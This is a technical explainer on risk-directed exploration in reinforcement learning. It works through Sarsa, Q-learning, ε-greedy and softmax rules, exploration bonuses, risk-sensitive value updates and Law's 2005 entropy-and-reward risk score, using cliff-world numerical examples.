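# Risk-directed exploration in reinforcement learning

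## How a reinforcement learner explores at random

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent or learner, works out how to behave by trying actions and recording the rewards that follow. It gets no examples of correct behaviour and usually starts without a model of its surroundings, so it has to explore by trying actions whose effects it does not know. A bad action does little harm in a simulator, but it can destroy a real robot or kill a patient. In risk-directed exploration, the learner reduces this danger by scoring each action for risk and trying the risky ones less often, while its estimates of what actions are worth in the long run keep their ordinary meaning.

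In her McGill University master's thesis, *Risk-Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Law (2005) had in mind machines that collect data on unexplored planets, clear toxic waste or recommend medical treatment. She objected that ordinary training repeatedly restarts the agent after fatal mistakes, which is rarely possible outside a simulator. These mistakes come from how an ordinary learner stores what it knows and picks its next action.

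### States, actions and values

At each time step, the agent observes a state s (for a robot on a grid, the square it occupies), takes an action a, receives a numerical reward r, and arrives in a new state s′. The standard model, the Markov decision process, assumes that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that gives each action a probability in each state. An episode is one run, from a starting state until the agent reaches the goal, dies or runs out of time.

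The agent's objective is to maximise the return, which is the sum of the rewards from now to the end of the episode, usually with later rewards counting for less:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, rewards of −1, −1 and +10 give a return of −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2, so an action with a poor immediate reward can still have a good return. The action value Q(s, a) is the learner's estimate of the average return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. In small problems, the learner stores these estimates in a table with one entry for each state-action pair, and often every entry starts at zero.

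A single step is enough to correct an entry. After it, the learner has a real reward in hand and can look up an estimate for the state it has reached, and the two together make a slightly better-informed guess than the old entry. The gap between the new guess and the old entry is the temporal-difference error, or TD error, written δ. The learner then moves the entry a fraction α of the way towards the new guess, where α is the learning rate:

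Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + αδ

Sarsa and Q-learning, the two algorithms on which most of the work on risk-directed exploration builds, differ only in the estimate they use for the next state:

Sarsa: δ = r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Q-learning: δ = r + γ maxᵦ Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a), where the maximum runs over all actions b available in s′

Sarsa, named after the sequence s, a, r, s′, a′, uses the action a′ that the agent takes next. Q-learning uses the highest-valued action in the next state, whether or not the agent takes it.

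### A path beside a cliff

The usual example is a grid on which the agent has to walk from a start to a goal along the edge of a cliff. The agent loses 1 point for every step and 100 for stepping off the cliff, which in one version of the task also ends the episode. Suppose the agent moves right along the edge, and the entry for that move is −12. In the square it reaches, the entries are −10 for right, −12 for up, −14 for left and −100 for down, which is over the cliff. Let α be 0.1 and γ be 1. The agent now explores and happens to choose down as its next action.

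Sarsa: δ = −1 + (−100) − (−12) = −89, and the entry falls from −12 to −12 + 0.1 × (−89) = −20.9.

Q-learning: δ = −1 + (−10) − (−12) = +1, and the entry rises from −12 to −11.9.

Both algorithms would have computed +1 if the next action had been right, so the whole difference comes from the slip. Sarsa includes part of the slip's penalty in its value for the move that brought the agent to the dangerous square, whereas Q-learning's value for that move is still based on what the edge would be worth to an agent that never slipped.

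If the agent acts at random on 10% of its steps, choosing evenly among four actions, each step along the edge carries a 2.5% chance of falling, or about 22% over ten steps. A fall loses roughly 90 points compared with walking on, so the risk of falling lowers the expected score by about 2.25 points per step along the edge. Walking one row further back adds only two steps to the whole trip. Sarsa therefore learns higher values for the safer row. Q-learning learns higher values for the edge, which is the better route once the agent stops exploring, but the agent keeps falling until then. If exploration gradually declines to zero, both algorithms settle on the edge.

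How much caution Sarsa shows depends on how much the agent explores. *13.7 On-Policy Learning*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, gives an example from a small world where the best first move is up, but up leads to a state in which random actions are very dangerous. Q-learning values up at 23.28 and right at 19.48. Sarsa with 20% random actions prefers right, valuing it at 9.27 and up at 7.90. With 10% random actions it prefers up again, at 13.95 against 13.04 for right. Sarsa therefore offers some protection, as a by-product of averaging the agent's random actions into the values. This changes which path the agent takes, but once the agent is in a dangerous state, it is still just as likely to take a harmful action at random.

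### ε-greedy and softmax

That chance depends on the action-selection rule. The simplest one in common use is ε-greedy: with probability 1 − ε take the action with the highest value, and with probability ε pick any action at random. With n actions and a single best one, the probabilities are

best action: 1 − ε + ε/n

each other action: ε/n

Versions differ slightly in which actions can be chosen at random. Law's draws from the full set, as above. *Smart Exploration in Reinforcement Learning using Absolute Temporal Difference Errors* (Gehring and Precup, 2013) splits ε among only the non-best actions, so with four actions and ε = 0.1, each non-best action has a 3.3% chance of being chosen instead of 2.5%.

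Under either version an action slightly worse than the best is exactly as likely as a disastrous one. Softmax selection, also known as Boltzmann selection, grades the actions by value:

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/T) / Σᵦ exp(Q(s, b)/T)

The temperature T sets how much the values affect the choice. When T is very high, all actions are almost equally likely, and as T approaches zero, the probability of choosing the best action approaches one. The two rules work out as follows for the square beside the cliff.

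| Action | Value | ε-greedy, ε = 0.1 | Softmax, T = 10 | Either rule, all values zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | −10 | 92.5% | 40.2% | 25% |
| Up | −12 | 2.5% | 32.9% | 25% |
| Left | −14 | 2.5% | 26.9% | 25% |
| Down (fatal) | −100 | 2.5% | 0.005% | 25% |

Once the values are accurate, softmax looks much safer than the other rule, with about one fatal step in 20,000 rather than one in 40. But before the agent has learned anything, all four values are zero, so both rules are as likely to choose the fatal action as any other, as the last column shows.

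The chance of stepping off the cliff can be higher than even. Each safe step costs 1 point, so with α = 0.1 the first safe move out of the square lowers that move's entry from 0 to −0.1. After the agent has tried right, up and left once each, the entry for stepping off the cliff is the only one still at zero. It is now the highest value in the square, so ε-greedy selects that move with probability 92.5%.

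Then the agent falls, and the entry for down drops to −10, a tenth of the way to the true value. Under ε-greedy, the probability of a repeat drops to 2.5% and stays there, because the random draw doesn't depend on the values. Under softmax at T = 10, if the other entries don't change, the probability is about 11% after one fall, 5% after two and 2% after three. A lower temperature would reduce it faster (at T = 1, to about 1 in 60,000 after a single fall), but because the same temperature applies to every action, the agent would also nearly stop trying harmless actions that merely look a few points worse. And since the table stores each state separately, the agent learns nothing from a fall about the next square along, where stepping off still has a value of zero.

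The obvious remedy is to explore less as learning goes on. Abbeel and Peters (2012), in *ICRA 2012 Tutorial on Reinforcement Learning*, list two faults of ε-greedy: the agent will "keep thrashing around once learning is done", and its exploration does not aim at the states it has seen least. They point out that lowering ε over time fixes only the thrashing. Even so, it greatly reduces the number of fatal choices made by an agent that already knows the danger. In 10,000 visits to the edge, a constant ε of 0.1 leads to about 250 fatal choices; if ε is instead 1 divided by the number of visits so far, the expected number is between two and three. That expected number keeps growing with further visits, but designers have a reason not to set ε to zero. As Law notes, the proof that Q-learning converges to the correct values requires the agent to execute every action in every state infinitely often,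 which includes the fatal actions.

### What makes the search undirected

*A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses Sebastian Thrun's 1992 distinction between undirected and directed exploration. Undirected methods select exploratory actions at random, without any knowledge specific to exploration. Directed methods use what the agent has recorded about its experience, commonly by adding a bonus to the value of little-tried actions. Softmax is undirected even though it uses the action values, because a value estimates return without recording how reliable the estimate is. If one action has an estimate of −5 after a thousand tries and another has −5 after one, softmax gives them the same probability. *13.5 Exploration and Exploitation*, another section of the Poole and Mackworth textbook, makes this objection to both ε-greedy and softmax.

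Random search can also be extremely slow. In the classic result, Whitehead (1991) analysed Q-learning with all values initially zero and a reward only at the goal. Until the agent first reaches the goal, every TD error is zero and the values don't change, so the agent wanders at random. Whitehead studied state spaces regular enough to reduce this wandering to a walk along a line, where each step that changes the distance to the goal increases it with probability P₊ and decreases it otherwise. If P₊ is above one half, the expected time to reach the goal grows exponentially with k, the distance from the goal to the farthest state. At exactly one half it grows linearly, and below one half it grows even more slowly.

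The expected search time rises very sharply as P₊ passes 0.5. For an agent that starts 10 steps from the goal in a space 100 steps deep, a random walk takes on average about 100 steps when P₊ is 0.45, about 1,900 when it is 0.5, and roughly 25 billion when it is 0.55. Whitehead thought P₊ would probably exceed 0.5 in many interesting problems. For example, a robot that tries to build an engine by fitting parts together at random will make far more useless or harmful moves than helpful ones.

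Law summarises the result by saying that the worst-case time grows exponentially with the number of steps needed to reach the goal. In the theorem, though, the exponent depends on the depth of the whole space, which can be much greater than the length of the best path. The theorem covers only wasted time, not the risk of irreversible harm, since the agent can undo every action in Whitehead's spaces.

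Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, disputed the pessimistic reading. They proved that the same algorithms become tractable after a simple change in how the designer represents the task or sets the initial values. In a later paper, *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, they specify the change in reward, which is to penalize the agent for every action it takes. Each tried action then looks worse than the untried ones, so the agent tries something new instead of drifting. This works very well for speeding up search in a world without fatal states. Beside a cliff, the same mechanism made stepping off the most attractive action in the square, so speed and safety conflict here.

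*The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL* (2023) observes that deep reinforcement learning, which replaces the table with a neural network, still often relies on ε-greedy and similar random rules, although theory predicts that they need exponentially many samples in the worst case.

### Entropy, noise and ignorance

A learner that is to treat dangerous actions differently needs some quantity other than the action value to go by. One candidate is how unpredictable the result of an action is. Outcome entropy measures this from the probabilities of the possible next states:

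H(s, a) = −Σ P(s′ | s, a) log P(s′ | s, a), summed over the next states s′

A step on ice might either carry the agent forward or slide it sideways. If each outcome has probability 0.5, the entropy (with natural logarithms) is 0.693, the maximum for two outcomes. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.325, and if the step always succeeds, it is zero. Because the formula doesn't include rewards, a one-in-ten chance of death has the same entropy as a one-in-ten chance of treasure, and a step that always leads over the cliff has zero entropy.

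Unpredictability has two sources. Noise, or aleatoric uncertainty, is randomness in the environment, while ignorance, or epistemic uncertainty, comes from having too little data. More experience reduces only the ignorance. If the ice slides the agent sideways half the time, the learner's estimate of that probability has a standard error of 0.25 after four tries and 0.005 after 10,000. But the entropy of the step is still 0.693, so the ten-thousandth step is as unpredictable as the first. Gehring and Precup point out that repeatedly visiting very random regions is wasteful, because the additional data will not improve the value estimates.

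The TD error mixes the two. An action that ends the episode with a reward of +1 or −1, with equal chance, has a true value of 0. When its entry is near 0, every try produces an error close to +1 or −1, however long the learner continues. Another action always gives a reward of +1. With α = 0.1 and an entry that starts at 0, its errors are 1, then 0.9, then 0.81, and they shrink toward 0 as the entry approaches 1. If the first try of the random action gives +1, the learner has seen an error of exactly 1 from both actions and cannot tell from that number which action's errors will shrink.

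## Directed exploration and risk before 2005

The directed exploration methods that researchers developed around 1990 typically pick the action with the largest sum

Q(s, a) + B(s, a)

where B is the exploration bonus. A separate group, writing mostly between 1994 and 2003, worked on danger. They changed what the agent learns, so that the values themselves came out lower for risky actions. As Law notes, the exploration methods took no account of risk.

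### Bonuses for the unfamiliar

Thrun's counter-based bonus of 1992 compares how often the agent has visited its present state with how often it has visited the states that an action leads to:

B(s, a) = c(s) / Σ P(s′ | s, a) c(s′), summed over the next states s′

Here c(s) is the number of visits to s, and the probabilities come from a model that the agent has in advance or builds by counting outcomes. If the agent has visited its square 20 times, an action that leads to a square it has visited 40 times gets a bonus of 0.5, and an action that leads to a square it has visited twice gets a bonus of 10. The rationale is that most of what the agent does not yet know concerns rarely visited states. Law objects that visit counts are a poor guide to accuracy, since some values take far more visits to learn than others.

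This bonus is dangerous beside a cliff. Suppose the agent has visited a square at the edge 20 times and fallen from it once, and the entries for moving right and down are both −10. Moving right leads to a square with 20 visits, so its entry plus bonus is −10 + 1 = −9. Moving down leads to a state with one visit, so its total is −10 + 20 = +10, and the agent steps off again. Each fall lowers both the entry and the bonus, but the bonus grows with every visit to the edge, so the agent always returns to the fatal action eventually.

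Sutton's recency-based bonus of 1990 depends on time instead:

B(s, a) = k√n(s, a)

where n(s, a) is the number of time steps since the agent last took action a in state s, and k is a constant. The environment may have changed in the meantime, so old knowledge needs checking. This bonus also has no upper limit. With k = 1, a fatal action that looks 90 points worse than the best one becomes attractive again after about 8,100 steps.

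Error-based methods, which Schmidhuber, Moore, and Thrun and Möller developed in the early 1990s, send the agent where its estimates have recently changed most. In the version that Ratitch (2005), in *On Characteristics of Markov Decision Processes and Reinforcement Learning in Large Domains*, describes, the agent stores the absolute TD error of the last update in each state, written Δ(s), and computes

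B(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) Δ(s′)

A large recent error means that the value was wrong and that neighbouring values probably need correcting too. The error can also come from falling off a cliff. If the entry is zero when the agent first falls from an edge square, the fall leaves a stored error of 100 in that square, and any action that reliably leads back to the square then gets a bonus of 100.

The variance-based methods began with Kaelbling's interval estimation (1993), which she designed for choosing among slot machines that either pay out or don't. The agent counts tries and successes, computes a confidence interval for each machine's chance of paying, and plays the machine whose interval has the highest upper end. A machine can have a high upper end because it pays well or because the agent has hardly tried it. For action values, the bonus is

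B(s, a) = zσ(s, a) / √n(s, a)

where σ is the standard deviation of the sampled values, n is here the number of tries, and z sets the confidence level (1.96 for 95%). If two actions have the same average and the same number of tries, the agent picks the more erratic one.

This bonus is zero for an action that always gives a reward of −100, because the reward has no variance, but it can keep the agent trying an action that is only occasionally disastrous. Suppose one action gives −1 nine times in ten and −100 the tenth time, while another always gives −10. The first has an average reward of −10.9 and a standard deviation of 29.7. After 25 tries its bonus is about 11.6, so its average plus bonus is about +0.7, well above −10. If the sample statistics match the true ones, the agent needs about 4,200 tries, including about 420 disasters, before it prefers the steady action.

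All four bonuses are local, in that they count only what the agent would learn from the next step. Meuleau and Bourgine (1999) passed the interval-estimation bonus back from state to state in the same way as reward:

N(s, a) ← (1 − α)N(s, a) + α[r + (1 − γ)B(s, a) + γ maxᵦ N(s′, b)]

The agent then chooses actions by N, which can lead it through familiar squares towards a more distant uncertain region. Sutton had earlier used recency in much the same way. The entries combine expected reward with curiosity, so they no longer estimate the return alone. Exploring towards distant regions did not always help. Ratitch cites a comparison by Dearden and colleagues in which Meuleau and Bourgine's method did worse on certain tasks than plain interval estimation or softmax.

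*DORA the Explorer* (Choshen, Fox and Loewenstein, 2018) later removed the one-step limit while keeping the action values separate. Its agent is still attracted to unfamiliarity, which it tracks by learning a second table in which every reward is zero and every entry starts at 1. If values are not passed back from later steps, an entry equals (1 − α)ⁿ after n visits, so its logarithm to the base 1 − α is the visit count. If they are passed back, the entry falls more slowly when much remains untried further along.

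In 1992, Thrun compared directed and undirected exploration methods on a simulated robot navigation task. Ratitch reports that the directed methods had a big advantage. The recency-based bonus did best, closely followed by a counter-based bonus in which old visits gradually counted for less. These two were the slowest to produce accurate action values, but they found good routes fastest and lost the least reward while learning. Ratitch adds that Thrun used a single maze-like task, the kind expected to benefit most from such bonuses.

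### Steering towards unpredictable actions

Counts, recency and errors all depend on what the agent has done so far. In *Using MDP Characteristics to Guide Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Ratitch and Precup (2003) instead computed a bonus from the dynamics of the environment. They had already studied what makes a task hard to learn. In *Characterizing Markov Decision Processes*, they proposed several measures, mainly of randomness, and found that two of them had a statistically significant effect on the quality of learning.

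The 2003 bonus, as Law describes it, is a weighted sum of two quantities. One is state transition entropy, which is another name for the outcome entropy H(s, a). The other is forward controllability, which measures how much the agent's choices will matter in the state it reaches next. The controllability of a single state is

C(s) = [H(O) − H(O | A)] / H(O)

H(O) is the entropy of the next state when the agent picks its action evenly at random. H(O | A) is the average entropy that remains for someone who knows which action the agent picked. On an icy ridge with two actions, left and right, suppose that each works 90% of the time and otherwise carries the agent the opposite way. Then H(O) is 0.693, H(O | A) is 0.325, and the controllability is 0.53. It would be 1 if the actions always worked and 0 if they made no difference. Forward controllability averages this over the states that an action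 leads to:

FC(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) C(s′)

Gehring and Precup later used "controllability" for a different quantity, computed from TD errors, and had the agent seek states where the effects of its actions are easier to predict. The entropy term in the 2003 bonus instead favors less predictable effects.

Ratitch's doctoral thesis explains why high entropy is desirable. An action with many possible outcomes takes the agent to a wider range of states, so the agent covers the environment more evenly. The action's sampled values are also likely to vary more, so the agent needs more of them for a reliable average. High forward controllability is attractive because decisions matter most where the agent can determine what happens, so it should learn those decisions first. The two terms can conflict, because highly controllable states tend to offer actions with low entropy.

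Ratitch tested both terms with Sarsa. In one version, the terms changed only the exploratory steps of an ε-greedy agent, making actions with high scores more likely. In the other, they were added to a recency bonus. The first test used ten randomly generated problems with 625 states each, five with low average entropy and five with high. The ε-greedy agent learned better policies with the new terms in every case but one. The exception was in the high-entropy problems with only 10% exploration, where favouring high-entropy actions made the results worse. Ratitch attributes this to the agent seeking out noisy actions without trying them often enough to average out the noise. Adding the terms to the recency bonus produced smaller but still statistically significant gains, and using both terms together was usually no better than using one. As a check, Ratitch also ran problems in which all actions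 had similar scores, and the terms made no difference.

The second test is more like the cliff problem. It used 30 grid worlds, each 25 squares by 25, with obstacles and slippery patches. The agent could move one square, which worked 90% of the time and otherwise left it in place, or two squares, which worked 70% of the time and otherwise took it to one of three nearby squares. One-square moves had an entropy of 0.46 bits and two-square moves 1.35 bits. An ε-greedy agent that weighted its exploratory steps by entropy alone therefore tried each two-square move about three times as often as each one-square move. On a slippery square, a two-square move also had a 20% chance of sending the agent to a random neighbouring square and losing it 2 points. The agent lost 3 points for bumping into an obstacle and 1 point for every step.

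The agent learned faster with either term than without it. For ε-greedy, this held in all six combinations of obstacles and slipperiness, and the final policies were close to optimal with or without the terms.

These results cannot show whether the method is safe. Ratitch scored the policies with exploration switched off, so penalties during learning did not count, and no square was fatal. This matches her stated aim of finding a good policy in limited training time rather than performing well during training. A slip that loses 2 points may be worthwhile if it shows the agent a new part of the grid, but the same bonus would favour a slippery step beside a cliff. Ratitch's thesis lists a "risk factor" among its five measures of a task, but leaves its use to future work.

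### Risk inside the learned values

Economists usually represent a dislike of risk by a concave utility function, under which each extra unit of gain is worth less than the one before. Control theorists applied such functions to the whole return. This is difficult in Q-learning and similar algorithms because they split the return into this step's reward and an estimate of the rest, and for most utility functions the utilities of the two parts do not sum to the utility of the whole. With a square-root utility, two rewards of 8 are worth 4 together but 5.66 if the agent values each separately and adds the results. Researchers who wanted a cautious learner therefore looked for other changes to the objective or the update.

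Heger's version of Q-learning, from 1994, values each action by the worst result that has followed it. For rewards, the update is

Q(s, a) ← min[Q(s, a), r + γ maxᵦ Q(s′, b)]

When actions are valued by their worst outcome, each entry in the value table can only fall during learning, so it has to start high. Under this rule, one fatal slip in a thousand crossings of an icy bridge gives crossing the same value as certain death.

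Gaskett tested this algorithm in 2003 on a cliff world with random movements, and Law reports the outcome. When the agent always took the highest-valued action, it learned to jump off the cliff from the starting square. In the worst case it would fall anyway, so jumping at once avoided the penalties for the steps before the fall. When it explored with ε-greedy, it learned a risky path very close to the edge. Gaskett concluded that the worst-case criterion is suitable only for games against an adversary.

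He proposed a compromise, in which a parameter β between 0 and 1 mixes the best and worst entries in the next state:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ((1 − β) maxᵦ′ Q(s′, b′) + β minᵦ′ Q(s′, b′)) − Q(s, a)]

Here b′ ranges over the actions available in s′. With β = 0 this is ordinary Q-learning. If the highest Q-value in a square at the edge is −10 and the lowest is −100, β = 0.5 gives the square a value of −55, as though the agent would choose to step off half the time. In Gaskett's tests with β = 0.5, the agent was as pessimistic as with Heger's algorithm, although it did sometimes reach the goal.

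Mihatsch and Neuneier (2002) left the targets alone and reweighted the TD errors, so that bad surprises count for more than good ones:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + αw(δ)

w(δ) = (1 − κ)δ if δ is positive, and (1 + κ)δ otherwise

The parameter κ lies between −1 and 1, and positive values make the agent risk-averse. With κ = 0.5, an error of −89 counts as −133.5 and an error of +1 counts as 0.5. If an action pays +1 or −1 with equal chance, its estimated value settles over many tries around −κ, here −0.5, instead of its true average of 0.

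The weighting makes no difference once the error reaches zero, so an action with a certain result keeps its ordinary value. The method therefore does not change the final value of a step that always leads over the cliff. The designer also has to choose κ carefully. Mihatsch and Neuneier suggested keeping it small until the algorithm converges and raising it in later runs, but this makes the agent least cautious when it knows least about the dangers.

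A third approach comes from finance, where Markowitz proposed in 1952 to measure the risk of an investment by the variance of its returns. Applied to a learner, the objective becomes

maximise E[R] − λVar[R]

where R is the return and λ sets how much the variance matters. Sato and Kobayashi gave a form of this for temporal-difference learning in 2000. Law lists its faults. Variance penalises unexpectedly good results as much as bad ones, and it can understate disasters that are severe but very rare. An action with a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 100 points, and otherwise no effect, has a variance of about 10. So does a coin toss for 3.16 points either way, and so does a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning 100.

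Geibel (2001) defined risk as the probability of ending up in a fatal state. The agent gets a second signal, which is 1 when it enters a fatal state and 0 otherwise, and it learns the expected sum of this signal in the same way as a return. Since a fatal state ends the episode, the sum is either 0 or 1, and its average is the probability of dying. A state is safe if this probability is below a limit ω that the designer chooses. To pick actions, the agent combines the two estimates:

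U(s, a) = λQ(s, a) − ρ(s, a)

where ρ(s, a) is the estimated probability of eventually reaching a fatal state after taking action a. Geibel starts with λ at 0, so that the agent first learns to be as safe as it can. He then raises λ in small steps until the number of safe states begins to fall. This puts the caution at the start, where Mihatsch and Neuneier had put it at the end.

Geibel's measure, ρ, separates death from ordinary loss, which variance cannot do. But it covers the whole future under a policy, and Law argues that bounding overall risk is not enough for a system in real-time use, which must also weigh the immediate consequences of each action. The agent also has to estimate ρ from experience, including experience of dying.

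The other three approaches all learn about danger by encountering it. Singh and colleagues (1994) avoided much of this by building collision avoidance into the agent's actions. Law reports that, in two navigation tasks, an agent without this built-in knowledge took 2,000 times more trials to perform as well, and crashed into walls more than 200 times. Law cautions that designers do not always have such knowledge, and that relying on it makes the agent less autonomous.

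### Law's three complaints

Law argues for a different method by raising three objections to putting risk into the action values. The first is that values learned from a conservative rule can make the whole policy too pessimistic. Gaskett's jumping agent is the clearest example, though the objection applies less to Mihatsch and Neuneier's method, because the designer can make κ as small as they like.

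Law's second objection is that an action can have a high long-term value and still be dangerous in the short term. Suppose an action has a 5% chance of destroying the robot on the next step, for a return of −100, and otherwise leads to a return of 50. Its average return is 42.5, which is higher than the 40 from a safe action, so a learner that compares only averages takes the 5% risk every time. Law wanted the agent to consider the immediate consequences and the long-term value separately.

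The third objection is that changing the values destroys information. An entry of −0.5 for the gamble between +1 and −1 no longer shows the gamble's average return, so a designer who later wants a less cautious agent cannot recover it from the table. Geibel's method largely avoids this problem because it stores the action value and the probability of death separately and combines them only when the agent chooses an action. This is consistent with Law's criticism, since she attributes the distortion to many of the earlier methods, not all.

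Her alternative was to base the exploration bonus itself on risk.

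## Law's 2005 risk score from entropy and expected reward

Law began with two intuitions about risky actions, that they may end badly and that their effects are hard to predict. Her score has one term for each:

Risk(s, a) = λH(s, a) − (1 − λ) E[R(s, a)] / maxᵦ |E[R(s, b)]|

H(s, a) is the outcome entropy, and E[R(s, a)] is the expected reward on the next step, averaged over the possible next states. The divisor is the largest absolute expected reward of any action in the state, so the fraction lies between −1 and 1. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of each term. Because the fraction is subtracted, a higher expected reward lowers the risk. Higher entropy raises the risk, whereas it made an action more attractive in the 2003 bonus from Ratitch and Precup, Law's thesis supervisor.

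Law adapted the formula from one that Yang and Qiu proposed for ranking gambles in *A measure of risk and a decision-making model* (2005). As restated in *Normalized Expected Utility-Entropy Measure of Risk* (2014), their version uses utilities, which cannot be negative, and divides by the highest expected utility available. Law's rewards can be negative, so she needs an absolute value in the divisor. Suppose every safe step has a reward of −1 and a fall has a reward of −100. Dividing by the highest expected reward, −1, would turn these into 1 and 100, and the fall would get the lowest risk score.

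In E[R], R means the immediate reward, as Law's abstract makes clear, although it stands for the return elsewhere in the thesis. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) calls this term the normalized expected return. The basic score covers only the next step, although the survey lists the detection of long-term risk as an advantage of the method. If an action takes the agent onto a ledge from which it will certainly fall three steps later, the reward term is zero, and only the action value can reflect the fall.

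### From risk to action

Law combines the score with the action value in what she calls the risk-adjusted utility:

U(s, a) = p(1 − Risk(s, a)) + (1 − p)Q(s, a)

The first part is the action's safety and the second is its long-term value. The parameter p, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between them. The agent uses softmax with U in place of Q. With p = 0 this is ordinary softmax, and with p = 1 the agent ignores long-term value. After each step, the agent updates Q with the usual Sarsa or Q-learning rule and recalculates the risk of the action it just took. The risk score never enters the update formula, so Law avoids the distortion she criticised in earlier methods.

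To calculate the score, the agent needs a model of each action's outcomes and rewards. It can have this model in advance or build it by counting, as with Thrun's counter-based bonus. If it has moved right from a square 20 times, and has reached the intended square 17 times, slipped to safe ground once and slipped over a cliff twice, it estimates the probabilities of these outcomes as 0.85, 0.05 and 0.1. It estimates the reward of each transition by averaging the rewards it has received for that transition.

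Such a model is unreliable at first. After one try, the estimated entropy is always zero because the agent has seen only one outcome. If the true probabilities are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.64, but the average estimate after two tries is only 0.24. Rarely tried actions therefore look more predictable than they are. García and Fernández object more broadly that the method can avoid risk only after the agent has learned the risk values correctly. They argue that it would be better to prevent dangerous situations from the start.

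### One square beside a cliff

In Law's grids, the reward is −1 for falling off a cliff, +1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. A move succeeds with probability 0.8. Otherwise the agent lands in one of the squares next to its intended destination, here with probability 0.1 on each side.

Suppose the agent is in a square with a long cliff directly below it. It has a correct model, but all its action values are still zero. If it steps down, all three possible landing squares are over the cliff, so the expected reward is −1. If it moves left or right, one of the two possible slips takes it over the cliff, so the expected reward is −0.1. If it moves up, all three landing squares are safe. The largest absolute expected reward is 1, so dividing by it changes nothing.

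Every action has outcomes with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, so they all have the same entropy:

H = −(0.8 log 0.8 + 0.1 log 0.1 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 0.639

With λ = 0.5, the entropy term adds 0.3195 to every risk score. The risk of moving up is therefore 0.3195, the risk of moving left or right is 0.3195 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.3695, and the risk of stepping off is 0.3195 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8195. With p = 0.6 and Q = 0, the utility of moving up is 0.6 × (1 − 0.3195) = 0.408. The other utilities are calculated the same way, and T = 0.05 gives the probabilities in the last column.

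| Action | Expected reward | Risk | Utility U | Plain softmax | Risk-adjusted softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up, away from the cliff | 0 | 0.320 | 0.408 | 25% | 47.6% |
| Left, along the edge | −0.1 | 0.370 | 0.378 | 25% | 26.1% |
| Right, along the edge | −0.1 | 0.370 | 0.378 | 25% | 26.1% |
| Down, off the cliff | −1 | 0.820 | 0.108 | 25% | 0.1% |

The chance of falling on this step drops from 30% to about 5%, and nearly all of the remaining risk comes from slips during moves along the edge. The entropy is the same for all four actions, so the difference comes entirely from the reward term.

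This protection depends on having the model in advance. An agent that has to build its own model, and gives untried actions a risk of zero, starts with a 25% chance of choosing each action, just like plain softmax. The score helps only after the first fall. At Law's learning rate of 0.25, that fall lowers the action value to −0.25. If the other actions were still untried, an agent that had fallen once would then step off about once in 450 choices with plain softmax and about once in 8,900 with the risk score. The model's counts and the action values are separate for each square, so the agent has to learn about the drop from each square separately.

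### Why the score has two terms

Entropy alone would rate an action that always leads to a fall as perfectly safe, and the reward term corrects this. Entropy is still needed because expected reward doesn't reflect the spread of outcomes. If one action gives +1 or −1 with equal chance and another always gives 0, both have an expected reward of 0. The first has an entropy of 0.693, so with λ = 0.5 its risk is higher by about 0.35.

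Law illustrates the point with two gambles that are both worth 100 on average. One pays 300 with probability 0.2 and 50 with probability 0.8. The other has four outcomes: 210 and 190, each with probability 0.2, and two that pay 33.3, each with probability 0.3. She judges the first less risky because its payoffs are generally higher and it has fewer possible outcomes, which makes it more predictable. It also has lower entropy, 0.50 compared with 1.37. But the first gamble is riskier if risk is measured by variance, since its standard deviation is 100 and the second's is 82.

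Entropy also depends on what counts as a separate outcome. If the two outcomes that pay 33.3 count as one, the second gamble's entropy falls to 0.95, although the gambler's prospects are the same. Law identifies each state by its row and column, so the three landing squares over the cliff are different states. A programmer might reasonably merge them into a single "fallen" state. Stepping off would then have zero entropy and a risk of 0.5 instead of 0.82, and the agent would choose it 5.2% of the time instead of 0.1%, although the physical danger would be the same.

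### How p changes the temperature

Law fixed the value of one action at 0, raised the value of an equally risky action from −1 to 1, and plotted the probability of choosing the second. The curves became flatter as p increased, so the agent chose the worse action more often. She attributed this to the safety term, 1 − Risk, which can be positive even for risky actions and so raises the utility of both good and bad actions.

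A positive safety term cannot be the cause, although Law does not go through the algebra that shows this. Dividing the utility by T gives

U/T = p/T − p Risk/T + (1 − p)Q/T

The term p/T is the same for every action, so it cancels out of the softmax formula. Replacing 1 − Risk with −Risk would make every safety term smaller by 1 and leave all the probabilities exactly as they were. What flattens the curves is the factor 1 − p in front of Q. The probabilities are the same as those from softmax with

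utility: Q − [p/(1 − p)] Risk

temperature: T/(1 − p)

Raising p therefore gives risk more weight relative to value and makes the agent's choices more random. The table shows the size of both effects at T = 0.05. Its last column gives the probability of choosing an action whose value is 0.1 below that of its only alternative, when both have the same risk.

| p | Weight on risk, p/(1 − p) | Temperature for Q, T/(1 − p) | Chance of choosing the worse action |
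|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 11.9% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 16.8% |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.083 | 23.1% |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.125 | 31.0% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 0.25 | 40.1% |

Varying p while holding T fixed therefore also changes the temperature for Q, so the results of such an experiment cannot be attributed to caution alone. At p = 0.6, for example, lowering T from 0.05 to 0.02 would bring the temperature for Q back to 0.05.

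Law wanted a function that made good but risky actions less likely without making bad actions more likely. She suggested replacing the softmax curve with one modelled on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose between gambles. The theory's utility function is concave for gains and convex for losses. Keeping T/(1 − p) constant is a simpler way to fix the part of the problem caused by temperature.

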